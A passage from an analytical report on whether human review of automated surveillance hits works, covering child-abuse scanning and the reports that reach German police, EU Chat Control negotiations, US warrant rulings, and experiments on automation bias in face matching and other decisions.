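Matching known images is the least intrusive method, but it often finds old abuse. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared in its reports more than 1.4 million times. A classifier or a grooming detector is more likely to find a child who is in danger now, but it also gives the reviewer more to read and harder judgements to make.

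### From the provider to the police

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Five companies made more than three-quarters of the reports, and 77% concerned users outside the United States. The total is a poor measure of how many children are being abused, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using it as one. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found suspected material in training data and could not supply usable information about an offender or a victim.

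A report about a user in Germany passes through four stages:

1. The company's software produces a hit. An employee may open the file, but if it matches a known image, the company may report it without anyone looking.
2. At NCMEC, software recognises files that analysts have labelled before, which spares staff from viewing them again. Analysts look at newer material. They labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, or about 40,000 a day.
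3. NCMEC sends the report to the BKA, the German federal police. Staff there check whether the content is criminal under German law, look for leads and work out which police force is responsible.
4. The local police investigate, and may search the suspect's home.

A BKA officer may therefore be the first person to open a particular file if it contains a known image, but employees of three organisations may see a new image before any local detective does.

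The BKA also sends out reports of its own, and nobody seems to have checked at least one of them. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The BKA admitted the mistake after journalists asked about it. Anyone who had watched a minute of the documentary would surely have stopped the report.

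### Half the reports to the German police

The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48.3%) were not. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), more than 500 reports a day were still arriving in June 2026, and about half were still not criminally relevant.

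Critics call these false reports. It is tempting to conclude that the software is wrong half the time, but the figure doesn't show that.

American companies report what American law and their own rules treat as abuse material, and German law differs. For example, it can be legal in Germany for a 17-year-old couple to make an intimate picture of themselves and keep it private. If software flags the picture, it has correctly detected a minor, and the BKA is also right to drop the report. Some reports start with a complaint from another user rather than a software flag.

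The companies' own moderators distort the figure in the other direction, because the BKA sees only the hits they let through. Suppose software flags 1,000 files, moderators discard 600 as harmless and the company reports the other 400. If the police find that 200 of those are not criminal, half the reports were unfounded, but 800 of the software's 1,000 hits were. Calculating the software's error rate would require the number of hits before any review and an agreed definition of an error.

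The BKA's check reduces the number again. Its president said that the BKA had passed cases to the state authorities 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is about once for every 13 incoming reports, although several reports can concern the same person. Still, the government stated in an answer published by the Bundestag (2025) that a considerable part of the cases the police solve already depends on these reports.

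### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his small son's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation, because it was a weekend during the pandemic. The father took them on his phone, and a doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, which Google closed two days later.

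Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identified him only as Mark. His pictures were new, so they could not have matched a list of known images. Google's classifier flagged them, and a human moderator confirmed the hit. The company then searched the rest of his account, found a video of his child in bed with an unclothed woman, and reported him. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer watch it, but he told Hill he could imagine filming his wife and son one morning after they woke up.

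Google's head of child safety operations told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. A better-trained reviewer might have. But much of what made the pictures innocent was in the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis, which no reviewer could have learned from the pictures alone. The moderator, working from the same evidence as the software, repeated its mistake.

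Mark did provide the context when he appealed, but Google rejected the appeal within days. Google had no simple way to verify his story, though it could have asked for the medical record.

The San Francisco police cleared Mark after an investigator obtained a warrant for the contents of his Google account, including his messages, searches, photographs and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to call him but couldn't reach him because Google had also cut off his phone service. Mark avoided prosecution because the police examined far more of his private data than the moderator had. Google still refused to restore his account.

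Hill found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same story. The two cases show that a sincere human check can fail even when the reviewer has the authority to reject the hit. Two cases are too few to estimate how often moderators make mistakes, and most wrongly reported people have little reason to tell a newspaper.

### When American police need a warrant

American courts have had to decide whether it matters that a company employee opened a file before the police did. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may generally look without a warrant at something a private party has already opened, as long as they learn little that is new.

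In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that its employees had classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. A police agent opened them without a warrant, then used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the agent had needed a warrant to open the attachments, and overturned Wilson's conviction.

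The judges gave two main reasons. Google's report contained only a general label for the images, so the agent learned much more when he saw them. He had also looked at files that no private person had viewed. A Google employee had once seen identical images belonging to somebody else, but this didn't help the government because Wilson had his own right to privacy in his attachments.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a hash match was not the same as someone viewing Ryan Maher's file, even though the match showed the police that the file was identical to one a Google employee had once viewed. The court still upheld Maher's conviction because it found that the police had acted in good faith.

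Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite result, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020). They considered a hash match so reliable that an officer who opened the file was only confirming what the match had already made almost certain. This is a strong argument about accuracy, since human review would add very little to an exact match if its only purpose were to catch errors.

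Under *Wilson* and *Maher*, an employee who opens a file has already exposed its contents, so a police officer who looks next intrudes less on the user's privacy. The effect is much the same even if the employee is careless or badly trained. European lawmakers require human review before a report goes out in order to protect the user, but under these two rulings a moderator's review can remove a protection, because the police no longer need a warrant to open the file.

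It matters whether the person who opens a file works for the company or the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), another appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government for this purpose, so its analysts cannot simply open a file on the company's behalf. This gives companies a reason to have their moderators open every file, which speeds up investigations but also means that more strangers see more users' files. Alternatively, the police can ask a judge for a warrant. The court in *Maher* accepted that a hash match might well give them enough grounds for one, so requiring a warrant need not let offenders go. But about two million reports a year lead to users in the United States, so seeking warrants for even a modest share would mean a great many applications.

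### Europe's temporary exemption

EU law normally forbids providers from monitoring private messages without users' consent. Since 2021 a temporary exemption has allowed messaging, webmail and internet telephone services to scan voluntarily for child abuse. The 2021 regulation required human oversight of the scanning and barred companies from reporting an unknown image or suspected grooming until a person had confirmed the hit. A match with a known image did not need that confirmation. This distinction fits the techniques fairly well, because matching a known image is easier than identifying a new one or detecting grooming.

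But confirmation can mean very little. The moderator who looked at Mark's photographs would have satisfied this clause.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament backed extending the exemption to August 2027, on the condition that scanning stay targeted and leave out encrypted messages (European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*). After negotiations with the governments failed, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*). The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

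The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically. According to Meister, they declined slightly, and the BKA could find no specific connection with the exemption's lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds. Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary goes too far, because a company's decision to keep scanning doesn't make the scanning lawful. These months also don't show what would happen without scanning. When scanning lost its legal basis in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

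In late July the Council gave final approval to a new interim regulation, which CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* describes as reinstating the lapsed framework. The new regulation runs until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

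### The permanent regulation

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed permanent rules, which critics call "Chat Control". Under the original proposal, authorities could order a service to scan messages, even if the service was encrypted. Companies would have to provide human oversight and have a person step in where necessary, particularly when the software might have made an error or had flagged possible grooming. A new EU centre would then examine the reports and discard any that were "manifestly unfounded" before the police received them. This second check would remove the Hans Zimmer documentary, but it probably would not have helped Mark, because a close-up of a child's genitals doesn't look manifestly innocent to someone who doesn't know about the infection.

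Negotiators have since provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but they still disagree about whom companies may scan. Meister (2026) wrote in June, in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, that governments want to let companies choose to scan all users, while Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects.

The governments also disagree about what voluntary scanning should cover. At least nine want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised in anoni.net's *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). Some would leave out grooming, and others would allow only known images. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, and to particular users whom a judge has approved in advance. Important points were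 still open on 2 December, though the next round of talks, due on 8 December, is expected to be the last (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

### Wrongful reports and unwanted readers

Human review prevents some harm. Because abuse material is rare, even an accurate classifier flags many innocent files, and without reviewers all these hits would reach the police. In 2024, BKA staff set aside more than 99,000 reports that might otherwise have led detectives to visit someone's home. Supporters of scanning can also point out that moderators see only what the software flags, so they never open most people's messages.

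But the people whom reviewers clear still lose some privacy. A mistaken hit here can expose a teenager's naked picture or a couple's private conversation to a stranger, whereas a mistaken hit on an airline passenger exposes a booking to an analyst. The Left Party MP Donata Vogtschmidt has objected that the unfounded reports to the BKA intrude on the intimate lives of minors, whom the system is meant to protect.

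Companies could reduce this by matching only known images, since a reliable match needs little or no human viewing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection group, regards such matching as effective and protective of privacy. But it would miss new abuse, so France and Hungary insist that scanning also cover grooming.

Reviewing hits doesn't change the search itself, which covers everyone who uses the service. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Defenders of scanning everyone need evidence that it finds children whom narrower searches would miss. Neither the number of reports nor a low rate of wrongful reports can show this.

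Parliament's plan would move the decisive human check to before the search, when a judge can still prevent the intrusion. Under that plan, Mark would probably never have come to Google's attention, since nobody suspected him of anything. But many abusers are not under suspicion either. A judge cannot approve the search of an account that the police have no reason to examine, and a small child is unlikely to report the abuse.

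## Experiments on people who check machine output

The Google moderator wrongly confirmed a hit on a father's medical photographs, and the mistake was discovered only because the police investigated. Most reviewers never learn whether they were right. In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and usually know the correct answers, so they can count the false hits that people accept and the true hits they reject, and measure how both numbers change when people see a machine's output.

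### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists describe such decisions with signal detection theory. The reviewer forms an impression of how strong the evidence for each hit is, and confirms the hit if that impression exceeds a personal threshold. A reviewer with a lower threshold confirms hits more readily, whether they are true or false. True hits tend to make a stronger impression than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, so it measures how well the reviewer can tell true hits from false ones.

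Researchers calculate both from H, the share of true hits that the reviewer confirms, and F, the share of false hits that the reviewer confirms:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who merely guesses has a sensitivity of 0. A positive threshold means that the reviewer is reluctant to say yes. Here are four invented reviewers:

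| Reviewer | True hits confirmed | False hits confirmed | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Balanced but less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The cautious and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling true hits from false ones, but the cautious one requires more evidence to confirm a hit. In the invented search described earlier, with 90 true hits and about 10,000 false ones, the cautious reviewer would confirm 62 targets and 700 innocent people, and the lenient one would confirm 84 targets and 3,100 innocent people. A manager may be able to move the threshold by telling staff to be stricter. Raising sensitivity is harder and usually takes better information or more skilled reviewers.

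Researchers also compare the reviewer's results with the machine's. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out three standards for effective oversight: taking over when the machine fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", which at its fullest means that the person and machine together do better than either alone. Under surveillance law, the reviewer's main task is to detect errors, and overall accuracy measures this poorly, as in the invented search. Suppose a machine is right 92% of the time. A reviewer who copies all its answers scores 92% and catches no errors. A second reviewer, who catches half its errors but wrongly overturns a tenth of its correct answers, scores only 87%, although only this reviewer protects people from wrong hits.

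### From flight simulators to risk scores

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out a problem, these students missed it more often than students who had no computer. They also followed its wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People who review surveillance hits can make this second kind of error by accepting a false hit, but they cannot correct for cases the software misses.

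Twenty years later, Green and Chen asked online participants to predict how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend or miss their trial. Participants who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not judge how accurate the score was. The scores also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. Green later based a policy argument on findings like these.

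Staff in a real office did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied an American child protection hotline where a fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They also knew what the caller had alleged, which gave them independent grounds for doubting a score.

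### How a label changes a judgement

A machine's answer can influence people even when they look as carefully as they would without it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. The researchers had assigned the labels so that half of this second group saw each pair with one label and half saw it with the other.

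| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Differences in how well the volunteers could tell the faces apart were small enough to be due to chance, but they clearly needed less evidence to accept a match with the "same person" label than with the other label. Haste doesn't explain this, because they had no time limit. Trust doesn't seem to explain it either. More volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet labels from the two sources had almost the same effect.

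Police officers who check live face alerts see only the equivalent of the "same person" label, so the most relevant comparison for them is between the rates of mistaken confirmation with that label (25%) and with no label (19%). At those rates, the label would lead to 600 more mistaken confirmations for every 10,000 false hits. The true difference could be much smaller or larger, because the margins of error overlap slightly and the face pairs were unusually hard to judge.

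An algorithm's answer seems to influence people more when faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this effect with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Telling people to ignore the machine may not help much. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, participants were less accurate when a label was wrong, even though they had been told to disregard the labels.

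### Passport officers and students

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested professionals at the Australian Passport Office, who use face recognition to find people applying for a second passport under another name. The software searched more than a million passport photographs and picked the eight that most resembled the applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, showed the applicant. Half the lists included the applicant.

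The 24 ordinary passport officers gave the right answer 48.1% of the time, and 48 students and members of the public did so 47.6% of the time. Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The officers had worked at the passport office for about eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. In an earlier test, reported in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and wrongly accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

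Seven specialist examiners, who analyse faces in suspected fraud cases, did much better on the lists, getting 69.1% correct. They missed the applicant about as often as the other groups but picked the wrong person less often. Their better results could be due to training, or people with a talent for faces may have ended up in the job.

The lists were hard partly because software that searches a million faces can find strangers who look very much like the applicant.

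### Face matching against the clock

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The participants judged whether each pair matched, then saw the result from a simulated face recognition system and judged again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

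With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. The advice changed 1,513 wrong answers into right ones and 138 right answers into wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants whose first answer had been a guess switched to its answer in 33% of cases, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

Shorter viewing times made people change their answers more often, but the researchers could not show that shorter times also made people accept more of the system's errors. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

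Even with the system's help, participants scored well below its own 92.3%, because they rejected a good deal of correct advice. This is a common result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to worsen performance when the AI was better at the task and improve it when the person was better.

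Passenger screening may therefore suit human review better than these face tests do. Most of the software's hits are wrong, and analysts can consult files the software has not used. But the finding does not guarantee that analysts will consult these files, or that the files contain anything useful.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried review in practice come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

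The Israeli army rejected this account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists, described its information systems as tools for analysts, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* article, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

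Outsiders cannot settle this without records of what reviewers examined and for how long. Even if a figure of 20 seconds were reliable, whether that was enough time would depend on the task. People usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces when nobody hurries them, so 20 seconds may be plenty for a simple check of identity or sex, but it is hardly enough to weigh the evidence that someone is a militant.

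If the commanders had ruled that a certain score was sufficient, a reviewer who approved a target on that basis might have been following orders rather than showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. When an organisation's procedures require staff to trust a system more than is warranted, the organisation is at fault, and testing individual reviewers will not reveal the problem.

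### Cadets, civil servants and bank staff

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

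People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how they responded to its advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The figures fit that idea, but they measure changed answers rather than mistakes, and some changes were good decisions.

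In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%. (As shares of all the trials counted, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9%.) The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested.

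Kahn and colleagues think that military education may have helped, but they did not test this directly. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is close to chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the groups also differed in other ways, such as nationality and when they were surveyed. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

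The paper's figures on the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, are harder to interpret. It reports that both groups did this in about 45% of trials, but it seems to have counted trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it can hardly have excluded the rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

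Civil servants resemble most surveillance reviewers more closely than cadets do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public sector decisions in the Netherlands, and people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert in any of them. In one, participants were more likely to accept advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. This pattern did not appear in the last experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

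A more recent experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is less encouraging. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Passenger data reviewers, who must also reject discriminatory hits, may have the same difficulty.

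### Explanations, arguments and scores

An explanation should in principle help a reviewer by giving them a reason to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A later research review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also warns that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Prompting people to verify the answer themselves works better.

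Recchia and colleagues tested a way to encourage such doubt. They gave 192 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers, and let them discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

In a second study, participants could check the model's longer answers online, and half of them also had the model's guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Analysts who look into a false hit could likewise become more convinced that it is real, since almost anyone's travel history contains something that looks odd to a person searching for it. Ordering analysts to spend longer on each hit might then make them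 more confident without making them more accurate.

Showing reviewers how certain the software is may be more useful. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues asked Londoners to judge 160 pairs of faces with and without help from a real face recognition system. The system got every pair right, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests. One group saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch", while another saw a similarity score.

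The help improved both groups' sensitivity by about the same amount, but nobody equalled the system's perfect result. The groups differed in their thresholds for saying "match". People who saw only the verdict became readier to say it, and much of this change came early in the test. Those who saw the scores were more careful when a score was close to the system's cut-off. With police cameras set to 0.64, an officer would have reason to check an alert that scored 0.65 more carefully than one that scored 0.9, but could do so only if the screen showed the scores.

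### Rare mistakes and rare targets

Only 10% of the pairs in that experiment showed two different people. Earlier studies had used equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but impostors are rare at a real passport desk. According to Mueller and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed about a quarter of mismatches when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only 10% were.

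This habit could cause opposite mistakes in different surveillance systems. London officers rarely see a false facial recognition alert, so they may not recognise one as false. Passenger data analysts see mostly false hits, so they may reject the rare true one.

Doctors also experience alarm fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to computer alerts after receiving too many that don't matter. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that American primary care clinicians were less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones. The study used records of ordinary work, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment could be.

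Alarm fatigue usually endangers the person the alert is meant to protect, but in surveillance it may protect innocent people. If it turned the balanced reviewer in the first table into the cautious one, the reviewer in the invented search would confirm 62 targets instead of 76, and would wrongly confirm 700 innocent people instead of 1,600. But real fatigue probably also makes reviewers less able to tell correct hits from false ones. Earlier research cited in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people got considerably worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session.

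### What happens after six months

Many of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas an analyst may use the same software for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 of the trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly.

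Suppose a passenger information unit starts to show reviewers a suggested decision next to each hit. These invented figures show what might happen to the share of false hits they reject:

| Reviewers | False hits rejected |
|---|---|
| Have never seen suggestions | 80% |
| See them today for the first time | 85% |
| Have seen them for six months | 70% |
| Saw them for six months, but not today | 75% |

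At first the suggestions improve results by five percentage points, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. The habituation effect is the difference between people who are used to the suggestions and people seeing them for the first time, here a loss of 15 points. Together, the two effects leave the unit ten points worse off than without the suggestions, although a trial on the first afternoon would have found an improvement. The last row shows the skilling effect. When working without the suggestions, reviewers who have relied on them reject false hits at a rate five points lower than colleagues who never had them.

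A common way to test such software is to have the same person decide every case, with the software's advice shown for some cases and hidden for others at random. But someone who has grown used to the advice may also decide differently when it is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi show with simulations that this design gives misleading results if people become more deferential, grow tired of alerts or gradually learn when to trust the software. They propose randomly assigning some reviewers to have the advice throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. The paper contains no new data on human reviewers, so how surveillance analysts change over time remains an open question.

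### From volunteers to analysts

Student and online samples are probably a fair guide to how well ordinary staff compare faces, since the Australian officers did no better than students, but they are a poor guide to the work of specialists. They also seem less reliable for predicting how often staff defer to a machine. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than young people in general, and the Dutch civil servants did not show the preference for stereotypical advice found in an earlier sample. A passenger data analyst could defer more or less than a volunteer, depending on training, instructions and recent scandals.

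Intelligence analysts also face higher stakes than the volunteers in Mueller and colleagues' study, who lost nothing if they let an impostor through. Analysts' fear of missing a threat may lead them to confirm more false hits than the experiments suggest. But knowing they will have to answer for a decision could make them more careful, as some of the research discussed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found. It is hard to say which effect would matter more in a secret agency.

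Medical studies, which make up more than half of the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, have the advantage of testing professionals on serious decisions. But a radiologist can order another scan and often learns later whether the patient was ill, while an intelligence analyst who rejects a hit may never hear of that person again.

Pattern hits raise a more basic difficulty, because they call for judgement and may have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Researchers could use old cases in which a search later found drugs, but they still wouldn't know the right answer for travellers whom nobody searched.

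None of these experiments tested passenger information staff on pattern hits or intelligence analysts on intercepted messages, and none followed surveillance reviewers over months of work in which perhaps one hit in a hundred is real. The closest field evidence comes from the study of London's early face recognition trials, where officers caught only about half of the false alerts.

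## Proposals for making review effective and testable

Despite this gap in the research, the law relies on passenger data analysts to make the screening of travellers suitable. Ben Green, who studied risk scores with Chen, thinks lawmakers should stop relying on people in this way.

### Green's case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues from the research that people mostly cannot do this well, although the policies assume they can. A promise of human review still reassures legislators and the public, so a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. If the algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

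Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and produce evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Some American city councils already vote on whether the police may use a new surveillance technology.

Review does catch errors. Staff at the child protection hotline overrode many of the wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and German passenger data staff rejected 59% of cases in 2025. Without these staff, the rejected cases would also have gone to the police. This is compatible with Green's objection, which is to using review as the main justification for an algorithm, so an agency can keep its reviewers and still have to show what they achieve.

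Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons for including a person in an automated process, including to give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the process down and answer for the result. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the software may still be worth having, because people who want to contest a decision need someone who can explain it and change it. This helps a traveller at the airport much more than someone whose phone records an agency has searched in secret.

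Having someone to hold responsible can also distract from a bad design. In 2017 ten sailors died when the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship. Crootof and colleagues explain that the navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and that the notice on the screen was too small for them to see which station was steering. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

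Green's alternative has weaknesses too. A council can approve a bad system, a secret programme can hardly go to a public vote, and an approval soon becomes outdated if the software or staff change. His most useful demand is that the agency prove its review works, and the agency should have to keep proving it after the system starts.

### Conditions an outsider could check

The EDPS shares much of Green's diagnosis. In its 2025 paper, it warns that human oversight cannot fix an inherently flawed system, and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) to argue that reviewers need the means and authority to overrule the software, enough information to judge its output, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS adds that employers should give reviewers time, training and software they can understand.

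An outside inspector could check some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether rejecting a hit needs a supervisor's approval | Informal pressure to confirm |
| Time | Hits per reviewer and minutes per hit | What the reviewer did in those minutes |
| Expertise | Results on cases with known answers | Skill on cases where nobody knows the answer |
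| Intention | Targets, bonuses and promotion rules | What the reviewer actually cares about |
| Understandable system | Whether reviewers can explain a sample of hits correctly | Whether they use that understanding under pressure |

Counting how often reviewers agree with the software is not enough, as the two invented offices that each accepted 95% of hits showed. The EDPS cites a real example, VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases.

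Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking human oversight. A checklist might cover whether someone has told reviewers about automation bias, or whether the system has a stop button. An empirical test would measure how many of the software's errors reviewers detect and correctly override over a set period. The checklist takes few resources, but a unit could pass it even if its reviewers caught no errors. Testing needs specialist staff, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update.

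Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. Surveillance may need the test earlier, because a large agency can easily produce a checklist that shows no problems. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 paper, argues more generally that explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to challenge a system should replace the claim that a human is involved.

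A Dutch case shows how an outsider can challenge a review without observing it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the minister responsible for tax, urgently requested a plan for testing the automated selection tools used by the tax authority, the Belastingdienst. According to the Belastingdienst's summary, one of the regulator's concerns was that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to prove that it was. An agency that keeps no evidence of what its reviewers do could therefore face criticism even if they work well.

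### What agencies have tried

Agencies and other organisations already use some of the proposed designs, though often in a weaker form or for different work.

| Design | Already in use | Still a proposal for surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the score | Some AI-assisted radiology | Hiding the score from analysts at first |
| Planted cases | Airport X-ray screening | Planting false hits |
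| Double review | Two people checking face matches in South Wales | Reviewers who don't know each other's answers |
| Caseload cap | Higher face-matching thresholds in London, though not tied to staffing | Thresholds set to the reviewers' available time |
| Written reasons | British interception and FBI searches for Americans | Reasons that must cite evidence the software did not use |
| Sampling | Audits of recorded searches and reasons | Regular samples of rejected hits |
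| Outside power to stop | Courts in the United States and France | A stop that follows automatically from a failed test |

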